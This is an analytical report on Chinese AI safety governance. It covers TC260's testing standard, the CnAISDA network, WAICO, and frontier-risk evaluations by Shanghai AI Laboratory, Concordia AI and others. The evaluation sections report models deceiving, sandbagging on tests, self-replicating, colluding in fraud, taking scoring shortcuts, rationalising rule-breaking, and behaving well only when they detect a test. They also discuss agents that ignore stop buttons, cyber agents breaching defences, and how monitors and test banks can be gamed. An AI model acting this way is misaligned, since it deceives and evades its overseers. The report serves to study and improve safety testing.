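Both texts list the same 31 risks in five groups: eight types of content that violate "core socialist values", nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations, seven violations of other people's rights, and two failings in sensitive services such as medical advice (inaccuracy and unhelpfulness). A company's question bank needs at least 50 questions on each risk in the first two groups and 20 on each of the others. These minimums add up to 1,130, so a company with a bank of 2,000 questions can choose the subjects of the other 870.

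| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures a company may have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable | 160 items |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable | 2% of the sample |
| The model's answers, by hand and again by software | 1,000 questions each time | 90% free of all 31 risks | 100 answers each time |
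| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | 95% refused | 15 answers |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused | 15 refusals |

The pass marks are the same in both texts, so TC260 had set them a little over six months before version 1.0 of the framework. For example, version 1.0 repeated in general terms the detailed requirements that companies already had to meet for filtering training data.

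In chapter 4, the 2024 text warned about deception, self-replication and weapons, but the required assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, so a company could complete all of it without considering the warning. The 2025 standard drops the warning.

The standard no longer mentions these risks, though TC260 may still have been interested in them, because the framework had taken them up in the meantime. Engineers work through the standard when they prepare a filing, and nothing in it requires a company to ask a question about nerve agents. Such a question could still come under the promotion of terrorism or danger to other people's health.

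The new standard adds some technical security requirements. Companies now have to check their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find, for example through fine-tuning or machine unlearning. The standard also has new rules for models that run on a user's own device. In its introduction to the translation, CSET questions how far regulators can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

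### What kind of research the test rewards

The standard gives companies a strong reason to filter training data better. They need classifiers that recognise all 31 risks and a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which they should update every week. Keyword filters often confuse an insult with an article about it, or miss new slang, so a research team that solves these problems can save its company a lot of manual work. Much of this filtering is censorship. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of a draft of the companion standard on training data, notes that the draft's definition of safety includes suppressing criticism of Party rule.

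The test's 90% mark applies to what the model itself produces, before other software processes it. A company with an unsafe model therefore cannot pass by filtering its answers, and has to change the model through its data or training.

Two refusal tests are better than one because a model that refuses everything gets full marks on the first but fails the second, which includes questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". To pass both, a model has to distinguish questions it should answer from similar ones it should refuse. Researchers can use the same training methods for frontier risks, though with different questions. For example, they can train a model to answer a farmer's question about pesticides but refuse a request for a nerve agent.

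A company can also score well without making its model much safer. It writes its own test questions, and the standard suggests using a bank of test questions to improve the model and then testing it again. The standard doesn't require the company to keep any questions out of training, so a high score may show only that the model has learned the company's questions. Regulators could fix this fairly easily by testing models on a few hundred unpublished questions of their own.

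The test requires only questions and answers, so it gives no reason to study how a model behaves over a long task, whether it hides abilities from testers or why it refuses. A model that behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested would pass.

Adding weapons to the list of risks would help little if the test kept a single overall pass mark. Suppose TC260 made help with biological weapons the 32nd risk and required 20 questions about it. In a bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them. A model could give dangerous answers to all ten, lose one percentage point and still pass. An overall pass mark makes sense for rude or inaccurate answers, where each failure does limited harm, but a single complete answer about a weapon could be enough for an attacker. A useful test for weapons risks would need its own pass mark, graders who know the subject and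 a measure of how much more the answers help than a search engine does.

### How many standards address frontier risk?

The count below depends on how "directly" is defined. It includes a document only if its main subject is help with weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. It relies on titles for most of the drafts, so it could miss a relevant clause.

| Documents | Number | Mainly about frontier risk | With some bearing on it |
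|---|---|---|---|
| The four main generative AI standards of 2025 and the emergency guide | 5 | 0 | 1 (the emergency guide, on hacking techniques) |
| Drafts and proposals on WG9's agenda in spring 2026, without duplicates | 10 | 0 | 4 (two on agents, one on AI-written code, one on risk grades) |
| The guardrails guide planned in January 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

That makes one document out of 16, and it may not even exist as a draft. The count would be higher if it included every standard on cyber misuse, because Concordia AI found some approved and unfinished ones in the draft standards system. The other WG9 projects cover government chatbots, children, training data, the detection of AI-generated content, human-like chatbots and companies' security maturity.

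Part of the explanation is practical. TC260 can write a standard for labels because engineers agree on what a label is and can check for it. There is no agreed test for whether a model would resist human control, and a premature standard could lock in a bad test. This is a fair reason not to set a pass mark yet, but it does not explain why TC260 has not published a method for trial use, as it did for generative AI services in 2024.

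The mandatory standard on agents is the most likely place for a first binding test of human control. The proposal already includes intervention and emergency shutdown. The drafters could require a tester to stop an agent halfway through a task, without warning, and check whether it tries to continue. If they only require the product to have a stop button, a company could pass with an agent that keeps working after the button is pressed.

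## The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of eight Chinese universities, laboratories and state institutes that presents itself abroad as China's AI safety institute. Some of the Chinese scientists who worry most about losing control of advanced AI helped build it. But in 2025 it had no staff, budget or research teams of its own, and its members ran the experiments that people associate with it.

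### Two names for one network

The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety before development, drops "research" and replaces "network" with "association". *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) suggests that the reversed order may be meant to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home. The organisers may also have avoided "network" because an International Network of AI Safety Institutes already existed.

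The organisers did not use the English name very consistently, so the order of "safety" and "development" is less likely to be a careful strategy. *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), their account of the launch from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, puts development first in the headline and safety first in the last paragraph. The word "network" is more informative about the body than the order of the name, because the members have kept their own leaders, money and projects.

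### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023 at the Bletchley Park summit, where China signed the joint declaration. A year later, the American government hosted the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), some Chinese experts joined parts of the meeting, but China was not among the network's ten initial members. DigiChina thinks this was at least partly because China had no such institute. The organisers may also have wanted to work only with like-minded countries.

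By then several Chinese groups were trying to become the national institute. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. A Shanghai group followed in July, and a Beijing institute that Zeng directs followed in September. That month Zeng also showed a slide with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" at the United Nations, five months before the association launched.

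Singer and colleagues credit CnAISDA mainly to a few "policy entrepreneurs", people who use their reputation and contacts to get an idea adopted. Besides Zeng, they name three people at Tsinghua University:

- Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that people would be "eliminated" by AI if they did nothing.
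- Xue Lan advises the State Council. He chaired the committee that issued the 2021 ethical norms, which already called for AI to remain under human control.
- Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, introduced the network to foreign readers in the South China Morning Post, although its website does not list her.

CnAISDA held its first event on 11 February 2025, as an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. More than 150 people registered on site. The association presented a document with six proposals, including scientific agreement on red lines, more investment in safety technology and help for developing countries with safety testing. The English text calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese text calls for early warning but does not mention thresholds. The difference matters to researchers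 because setting a threshold requires deciding what to measure and which result is too dangerous.

The document also says that the international community should be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models, which is hard to reconcile with open-weight releases. Fu's article defended open models, arguing that outsiders can find their faults more easily, but conceded that they may be more vulnerable to misuse.

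### The members and the government's part

| Member | Type of institution | What it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University | The network's address, its telephone number and many of its experts |
| Peking University | University | Academic research |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | State research institute | Zeng's work on AI ethics and safety |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Its own large models and tests for severe risks |
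| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | State-backed laboratory | Technical research and conferences; red-teaming with Singapore |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute | Organisation of the Paris event |
| CAICT | Institute under MIIT | Tests, standards and the company pledges |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Institute under MIIT | Links to industry bodies, such as the semiconductor association |

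CCID stands out among the members because it had played little part in international AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industrial development interests. The network does not include TC260 or CAC, the regulator that decides which AI services may reach the public. The new Beijing institute and its Shanghai counterpart are not members either, although Zeng takes part through the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

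Fu wrote that institutions had established CnAISDA with government support. In July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, became the first official to confirm this publicly, using almost the same words. His statement makes the commission a plausible sponsor, but he did not say which department had approved the network or what the network had to do in return.

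A network suits the government because the government does not have to choose between rival institutions or give any of them new powers. It also suits the members, who gain a national title without giving up control of their work.

### Is it an AI safety institute?

No treaty or standard defines an AI safety institute. CnAISDA meets the broad definition used by Singer and colleagues, which can include any government-backed organisation responsible for reducing AI risks. A stricter test requires a body to have an official mandate, its own staff and budget, and access to models, and to publish its test results.

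| Requirement | Britain's AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official mandate | Yes; a government body | Yes; a government body | Partly; government support, but no published mandate |
| Own staff and budget | Over 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year, in 2025 | Yes, within the Commerce Department | None apparent in 2025 |
| Access to models | Through cooperation with companies | Through cooperation with companies | None known beyond what its members have |
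| Published tests | Yes, along with software for running them | Yes | Under members' names |

CnAISDA therefore meets half of one requirement out of four. The evidence on staff and money is the oldest in the table. The Carnegie researchers found neither in June 2025 and repeated the finding that autumn in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an article based largely on their earlier paper. The network could have hired people since.

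CnAISDA's structure alone should not count against it, since Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations. When France and India announced theirs in January 2025, neither country mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. CnAISDA raised concerns about catastrophic risk a month later, so it resembles the original British institute more in its stated concerns than in its structure.

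Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so outsiders can test them after release without the developer's cooperation. Testing before release requires that cooperation or a legal power to demand it.

In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, Paul Triolo thinks that China is dividing AI safety work among specialised organisations, and that foreigners were mistaken to look for a single Chinese institute. Shanghai AI Laboratory builds much of the testing infrastructure, while groups in Beijing work out which risks to test for and how the results should fit into governance.

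China has some capacity to test advanced models despite CnAISDA's missing budget, but someone still has to act on the results. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. The laboratory also trains its own models, so competitors have a reason to withhold unreleased ones from it. A network could help by appointing a neutral team from several members, but that team would need a mandate and money.

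### What the network has done

CnAISDA's largest known event after its launch was a three-hour plenary on development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI reports that it was the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on AI safety. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and CAICT's Yu Xiaohui, who warned about CBRN misuse. The network also hosted panels on risks from AI agents and technical ways to verify international agreements.

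CAICT and its partners also released the expanded company pledge at the plenary. A CAICT website listed five new signatories (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) alongside the original 17. But according to AI Frontiers, DeepSeek did not join the second round. The website's total may combine the supporters of both versions, so the 22 companies may not all have accepted the newer text. CnAISDA contributed the venue and its name, since the original pledge predated the network.

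On 18 July 2026, during the same annual conference, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, reports more than 70 participants, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India. Yao named three groups of risks: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", presumably the weakening of people's own thinking. The participants also discussed what role AI safety institutes should have, which suggests that CnAISDA's own role was still unsettled.

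A private meeting can be more useful than a plenary because engineers may admit that a test failed, or explain how a model got around it, when they would not do so in public. However, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone did. The account of the evening lists subjects and speakers but no joint test, shared data or agreed method.

Members presented their own technical work that night. Yao introduced a Tsinghua team's benchmarks and its automated evaluation of frontier models. Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "safety capability maturity model", a scale for judging how well an organisation manages AI safety. The laboratory and Concordia AI, which is not a member, had published a framework for severe AI risks in July 2025, with tests of 18 models.

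To attribute such work, one can ask who signed it, who paid for it and whether it would have happened without the network. By the first two criteria, these projects are the members' research. The third is harder to judge, because a meeting can lead two laboratories to compare methods or start a project together. If CnAISDA published a test that several members had designed and run jointly, it would have a much better claim to be doing research itself. Until then, counting its output separately from its members' output will count the same work twice.

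### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has since created a much more ambitious body for AI diplomacy, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the July 2025 conference, and Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that November, according to Fudan University (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. Eight more had joined by early August, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

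WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. WAICO's three priorities are to help countries build AI capacity, to match those that need AI technology with suppliers, and to support the United Nations. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Xi calling the new body an "important milestone in the history of AI development".

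One can reasonably argue that WAICO will take over CnAISDA's main function, which is representing China abroad. WAICO has a treaty, a permanent headquarters and the president's public support, all of which CnAISDA lacks. Their work also overlaps. The Paris document includes a request that leading AI countries help others with infrastructure, training and safety testing, and infrastructure and training are now close to the centre of WAICO's programme. Ministries and well-known professors have limited time, and they may prefer to spend it on the organisation that Xi launched.

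WAICO's membership list is the best evidence against it taking over the association's role. Of the ten initial members of the international network of safety institutes, only Kenya is among WAICO's 37 members. The nonmembers include Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and the European Union. WAICO could offer them observer status, but an international organisation cannot represent China in a meeting of national institutes. China would still need a Chinese body to do that, and its own institutions would have to do the technical work.

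Events since the signing suggest the same, though they cover only a short period. CnAISDA held its closed-door meeting two days after the ceremony, with guests from several countries that had not joined WAICO. The organisers' report, published on 22 July, still described CnAISDA as representing China in exchanges with safety institutes around the world. According to SESEC, WAICO had not settled its leadership by early August.

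WAICO has probably drawn political attention away from CnAISDA, though perhaps not taken over its function. Alvin Wang Graylin, one of Triolo's co-authors, considers WAICO the main institutional development of the 2026 conference. He describes it as a project to build infrastructure and capacity in the Global South, and sees few signs that it focuses on severe risks.

WAICO could still become relevant to safety research. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* includes one contributor's view that WAICO could make AI safer worldwide if it encouraged stricter tests of Chinese and other models. Its members would have good reason to ask for such tests. For example, a health ministry in Zambia that builds a service on a Chinese open-weight model would need to know how the model fails, but may not have the staff to find out. The Council can set up working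 groups, so it could create one on testing and ask CnAISDA's members to help.

### Diplomatic front or channel to policymakers?

CnAISDA can be seen as mainly a diplomatic front because it launched in Paris, had an English-only website when researchers checked in 2025, and had no apparent role in testing models domestically. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mostly to gain a place in international discussions, though they take its experts' concern about catastrophe seriously.

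Graylin's conversations in Shanghai in July 2026 support this view. Contacts close to China's regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He found that AI developers largely did not prioritize loss of control, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. If CnAISDA had been a strong channel to regulators for 18 months, they would probably have shown more interest in its main concern.

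Those who think the network has a channel to China's leadership point to the people involved. Xue advises the State Council, and Xi has sent Yao a public letter of praise. Singer and colleagues suggested that the network's experts might have influenced the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI. However, the scientist who briefed the Politburo that day was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a member of the network. Zheng later warned that AI in charge of its own training could escape human control, so the leadership may have heard about the danger from someone outside the network.

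Xi's speech in July 2026 is slightly better evidence of influence. It contained his first known reference to loss of control specific to AI, according to DigiChina. Triolo reports that a leading safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". But TC260 warned about loss of control before CnAISDA existed, and Xi's speechwriters could have taken the idea from those warnings.

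Standards are the most concrete way for the network's experts to influence policy. Zhou Bowen and Wei Kai, two of the experts on CnAISDA's website, also help to lead TC260's working group on AI safety. The group plans to work on companies' security maturity, the same kind of problem that Xu Jia of Zhou's laboratory addressed at CnAISDA's July meeting. Zhou and Wei probably owe their positions to their own institutions, which had expertise and official connections long before the Paris launch. CnAISDA may have added to their standing, and it gives them a regular reason to discuss frontier risks with foreign colleagues, but their authority to turn those discussions into Chinese standards comes from TC260.

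## How Chinese laboratories and evaluators test for frontier risks

Much of China's public evidence on frontier risks comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. They test models for dangers that TC260's framework describes but its finished standards leave out, such as help with biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and deception. Their results suggest that models' abilities have grown faster than their safeguards, and that safeguards against loss of control have improved least.

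The two organisations published their own Frontier AI Risk Management Framework ("the Shanghai framework") in July 2025, two months before TC260's version 2.0, so it was not simply a response to that version. However, version 1.0 had already named weapons and loss of control as risks. The laboratory may also influence TC260 through Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's working group on AI safety and co-wrote the laboratory's latest test report.

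### Who does the testing

| Body | Status | Part in testing |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT | State-run, under MIIT | Tests of hallucination and coding models; certificates |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed research institute | Tests of other developers' models for severe risks |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Research institute that shares staff with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences | A broad set of tests, from robots to existential risk |
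| Fudan University | Public university | Automated tests of agents |
| Concordia AI | Independent social enterprise, by its own description | Risk index for models from 15 developers |

An evaluator can be independent of the state without being independent of developers. Concordia AI wrote the Shanghai framework with a laboratory that trains its own models. In November 2026 it published another, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, with Z.AI, also known as Zhipu (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Such cooperation brings safety methods into companies, which badly need them. AI Frontiers reported in October 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit. But the cooperation also means that Concordia AI may end up evaluating a partner's models.

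Neither edition of Shanghai AI Laboratory's test report includes InternLM, the laboratory's own family of language models. This removes one conflict of interest but leaves the models of a leading state-backed developer out of the series.

### Yellow lines, red lines and the AI-45° Law

The laboratory's website for the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* sorts risks by where the threat comes from:

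- **Misuse:** malicious people exploit what a model can do.
- **Loss of control:** a model tends to undermine human control.
- **Accidents:** an operator makes a mistake, or a model misjudges a situation, in a safety-critical system such as a power grid.
- **Systemic risks:** AI spreads through a society whose institutions are not ready for it.

Loss of control here means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. This is much narrower than the Chinese usage that includes a faulty warehouse robot. It can also happen passively, when people gradually give up oversight without any system resisting them. This resembles the worry in the preface to TC260's version 3.0 about AI that improves itself faster than people can check.

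The laboratory sets its warning levels using what it calls E-T-C analysis, which considers the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. For example, a hospital network might run old, unpatched software (the environment), a criminal with little training might want to extort money from the hospital (the source), and a model might be able to find and exploit the flaws on its own (the capability). Together these form a concrete threat scenario, though none of them is enough for a disaster alone.

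Such a scenario marks a yellow line, or early warning. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept, for instance the collapse of hospital care across a region. The lines divide models into three zones, each with its own consequence:

| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Release the model as usual and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Strengthen safeguards and restrict how people can use it |
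| Red | Suspend development, release or both until the risk is low enough |

The zones are voluntary, like the AI Industry Alliance's pledge, but they go further. The pledge lets companies choose their own baselines and does not commit them to stop at any point.

The framework is based on the "AI-45° Law", which, despite its name, is a goal: safety should improve in step with capability. Equal progress on both would form a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposes to reach this goal in three stages. Developers would first make models approximately aligned, then make it possible to intervene in them, and finally build models that can reflect on their own behaviour. The paper also distinguishes "endogenous" safety, which is built into the model, from "exogenous" safety, which comes from outside. Training a model not to write malware is endogenous,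 while using a separate program to block the malware is exogenous. The distinction matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the exogenous protections.

Nobody can measure the angle because capability and safety have no common unit. The law is still useful for asking whether a developer's newer, more capable models are also safer. The laboratory's own test results on that question were discouraging.

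### The first round of tests

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests of 18 models that were available by 10 July 2025. Eight were Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the other ten came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The researchers first measured the models' general ability on 12 benchmarks, using the laboratory's own software and an open-source tool from Britain's AI Security Institute. They then tested the models in seven areas of risk.

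| Area | What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking puzzles; carrying out an attack without help | All models green |
| Biology and chemistry | Dangerous knowledge, refusals, finding errors in laboratory protocols | Yellow could not be ruled out for most |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models yellow |
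| Deception and scheming | False statements under pressure; doing worse on purpose in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to share the developer's goal while pursuing another | All models green |
| Self-replication | Setting up a working copy on another machine without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Groups of agents that commit fraud together | No zone assigned |

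No model reached a red zone, but newer models tended to score worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion, the opposite of the trend recommended in the AI-45° Law.

The green result for "uncontrolled AI research" is less reassuring than the name implies. As the report describes it, the experiment tested whether a model hides its real goal during development, not how much the model speeds up AI research, which matters more for the self-improvement danger in version 3.0.

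The seven areas also leave out accidents, one of the Shanghai framework's four kinds of risk. TC260's draft standards on agents deal at length with such ordinary failures, so these tests are less useful to standard-writers than the shared vocabulary suggests.

### The 2026 edition

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) selected 13 newer models for the second edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published in February 2026. Eight are Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi K2, Zhipu's GLM-4.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, but none is from DeepSeek. The foreign models include GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The new edition updates five areas but not biology and chemistry, where the first edition's findings were least certain.

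The cyber tests are the most detailed. Ten of the models worked as attacking agents in 32 sealed-off environments, with up to five attempts at each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, solving about ten of the 17 tasks that involved one known flaw on one machine, a score of 0.59. Its score fell to 0.37 when it had to pick out the vulnerable machines in a group, and to 0.13 when it had to use one machine to reach the next. No model completed the longest chain of attacks.

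Liu and colleagues write that no model got past modern defences, but their results table shows Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 each succeeding against one of the three defended targets. The table is probably right, because the three models' overall scores add up only if those successes are counted, and Liu and colleagues also name the wrong model as the weakest in the same discussion. The sentence may be left over from the 2025 version of the test, in which every model failed. A change from none to one in three would be an important early warning, so the laboratory should correct the discrepancy. The new edition's summary table also omits the zone ratings, which makes it hard to tell whether these models have crossed the yellow line.

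The researchers found that a model could become dishonest in unrelated subjects if only 1–5% of the examples in its further training were flawed. China's standard for generative AI services allows up to 4% of a hand-checked sample of training data to fail. That limit applies to banned or discriminatory content, whereas the experiment used examples of bad behaviour. Even so, the finding gives reason to doubt that a percentage pass mark for data can protect a model's honesty.

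The edition also covers agents that change through use, by storing memories and making their own tools. Some learned shortcuts that satisfied the scoring system but not the task, or reused unsafe tools. Reminding them to be safe gave only superficial protection. Agents that took part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, showed no clear decline in safety. These experiments are directly relevant to the memory and tool-use risks that TC260 listed seven months later in version 3.0.

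Liu and colleagues also tested remedies. In one experiment, an attacking agent looked for flaws in a system and a defending agent repaired them. A repair counted only if the attack then failed and the service still worked, so the defender could not succeed by switching everything off. Another method made models' opinions shift up to 62% less under manipulation, without making the models less capable.

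### Tests of agents by other groups

Chinese researchers have produced many tests of agents since 2025, including several of how agents behave when finishing a task conflicts with obeying limits. In a study by Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the state-owned operator China Mobile, ten models faced tasks they could complete only by doing something harmful. Concordia AI reports that eight of them misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Stronger reasoning mostly replaced hidden deception with open, rationalised rule-breaking. China Mobile also helps lead the drafting of China's mandatory standard on agents, so people close to this research may be able to influence what the standard tests.

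In experiments by a Fudan University team, by contrast, weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones learned to present misaligned actions as legitimate. The two studies used different situations, and together they suggest that a monitor should look for both concealment and open violations. The Fudan team's main contribution was a way to build tests with fewer resources. Ordinary code runs the files and databases, which have to stay consistent, and a language model writes the dialogue.

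Shanghai AI Laboratory developed AgentDoG, a program that monitors AI agents. It flags unsafe behaviour and explains where the risk came from and what damage could follow. The laboratory released the program openly, along with 500 agent interactions that people had checked. These interactions are useful to drafters of standards, who need worked examples of what counts as a failure.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest scope. Zeng Yi's Beijing institute and its partners tested more than 20 models and found weaknesses related to agents, robots, AI for science, social effects, and catastrophic and existential risks. This breadth helps researchers choose what to study next, but tests this broad cannot examine each danger very deeply.

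### Concordia AI's risk index

The Shanghai reports are snapshots of different models. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in 2025, tracks changes over time. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control.

The platform calculates its index from two scores for each model. The Capability Score reflects dangerous knowledge and skills, such as exploiting software flaws. The Safety Score reflects how well the model refuses harmful requests, resists attempts to get round its safeguards and stays honest. Risk rises with the Capability Score and falls with the Safety Score. Concordia AI's summary of its first report, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, does not give the formula for combining them.

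The formula used to combine capability and safety scores can change how an index ranks models by risk. For example, one hypothetical model might score 80 for capability and 90 for safety, and another 50 and 60. If the index multiplies capability by the safety shortfall (100 minus the safety score), the first model gets 80 × 10 = 800 and the second gets 50 × 40 = 2,000, so the less capable model appears two and a half times as risky. If the index subtracts safety from capability, both models get −10.

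In its report for the third quarter of 2025, Concordia AI found that the highest risk index recorded so far had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. This measure cannot fall, even if every new model is safer, because it records only the highest index to date. Among individual model families, GPT and Claude stayed at a low level of risk, while DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax became riskier and then safer again in cyber, biology and chemistry. The risk index for Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply in biology.

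The separate safety scores are easier to interpret than the index. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20%. On an honesty test, four models scored above 80 out of 100, and 30% scored below 50. Reasoning models were much more capable than others but about equally safe, which again falls short of the AI-45° Law.

In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that developers know how to train a model to refuse harmful requests but have no equally dependable way to make it honest when deception would help it achieve a goal. To train refusals, they can collect harmful requests, reward the model for refusing them and measure the result. Chinese companies already do this for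 the refusal tests in the generative AI standard.

The measurement may also be part of the reason. In its first report, Concordia AI treated honesty as an early warning for loss of control, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. That is reasonable, but a model can tell the truth in a question-and-answer test and still exceed its permissions as an agent. Better containment would also reduce the danger without raising the honesty score.

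Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July 2026. On 12 August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold, compared with 17–50% in the first report, and that several models had crossed a key threshold. More capable models are a plausible cause, since agents improved quickly in 2026. But the new version may also have changed the scale of the indices, and only rerunning older models on the new tests would show how much of the rise came from the models.

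### Old models, weak elicitation and arbitrary thresholds

Test reports go out of date quickly. The first Shanghai edition included Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini but not the stronger Claude Opus 4 and o3. Testing for the second ended on 31 January 2026, before the release of Kimi K3 and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate by METR that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, by the end of November 2026 agents could handle tasks about 2.7 times as long as when the testing ended. The failures in the 2026 cyber tests are therefore weak evidence about current models.

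Testers may also fail to bring out everything a model can do, a problem known as weak elicitation. The Shanghai researchers gave each agent five attempts and at most 150 steps, while a determined attacker could pay for thousands of attempts and build better tools. Some models failed with detailed instructions but succeeded with simple ones, which shows how much a result can depend on the prompt. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, by miclchen, points out that a safety case based on what a model cannot do may underestimate the model because of weak elicitation.

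According to the British AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models began to complete expert-level cyber tasks in 2025, the same year that Shanghai AI Laboratory rated every model green for cyber offence. The tests and models differ, so both results can be correct. But AISI works with the developers, and access can make a large difference. Paul Triolo notes in Graylin and colleagues that serious evaluation needs saved versions of a model and data on its internal activity. The Shanghai researchers can download an open-weight model and examine its internals, but they have no known right to do the same with a closed one. Several people in China also told Alvin Wang Graylin that American chip restrictions leave laboratories with less computing power for safety tests. They have an interest in making that argument, though thorough testing of agents does use a lot of computing power.

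Thresholds are the hardest part to defend, and biology is one example. The July 2025 report gave the ability to find errors in laboratory protocols a lower risk rating than knowledge of hazardous biology. A few months later, Concordia AI reported that four models were better than human experts at finding such errors. The laboratory had also tested one of them, o4-mini. Whether this result should count as an early warning depends on how much the skill would help an attacker who still has to obtain materials and do the physical work, which a written test score cannot establish.

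Ratings for self-replication also depend on where the threshold is set. Shanghai AI Laboratory put most models in the green zone in July 2025, but its later study, as summarised by Concordia AI, found a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication in more than half of 21 models. The later study separated four stages, from noticing a problem with the model's own operation to checking that a copy had achieved its purpose. Many more models would fall in the yellow zone if the threshold were an intention to copy rather than a working copy.

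Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warned that the more precisely someone defines a red line, the less it reflects the danger it is meant to capture. A developer could stay just below a benchmark score while its model became dangerous in a way the benchmark missed. But if the line is vague, a developer can always argue that its model has not crossed it. The Shanghai framework partly avoids this tradeoff by tying its lines to threat scenarios, though testers still have to decide which score indicates that a scenario is realistic.

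## How the technical priorities compare with Western agendas

China's official priorities overlap most with British, American and European ones on cyber misuse and the security of AI agents. They differ most on content and on how people could oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. Only China requires such extensive testing of content. The British government funds research on overseeing more capable systems, while TC260 mentions the problem only in general terms. The Western agendas also differ a lot from one another. On alignment and employment, for example, the Chinese agenda is closer to the British one than the American agenda is.

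### Which documents to compare

Britain has the most detailed public plan. *Our Research Agenda*, from the country's AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out priorities in 11 areas, with methods, finished tests and open problems. The government released it on 6 May 2025, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). AISI's work has probably changed since then, because the agenda predates the agent break-ins of 2026 and version 3.0 of TC260's framework.

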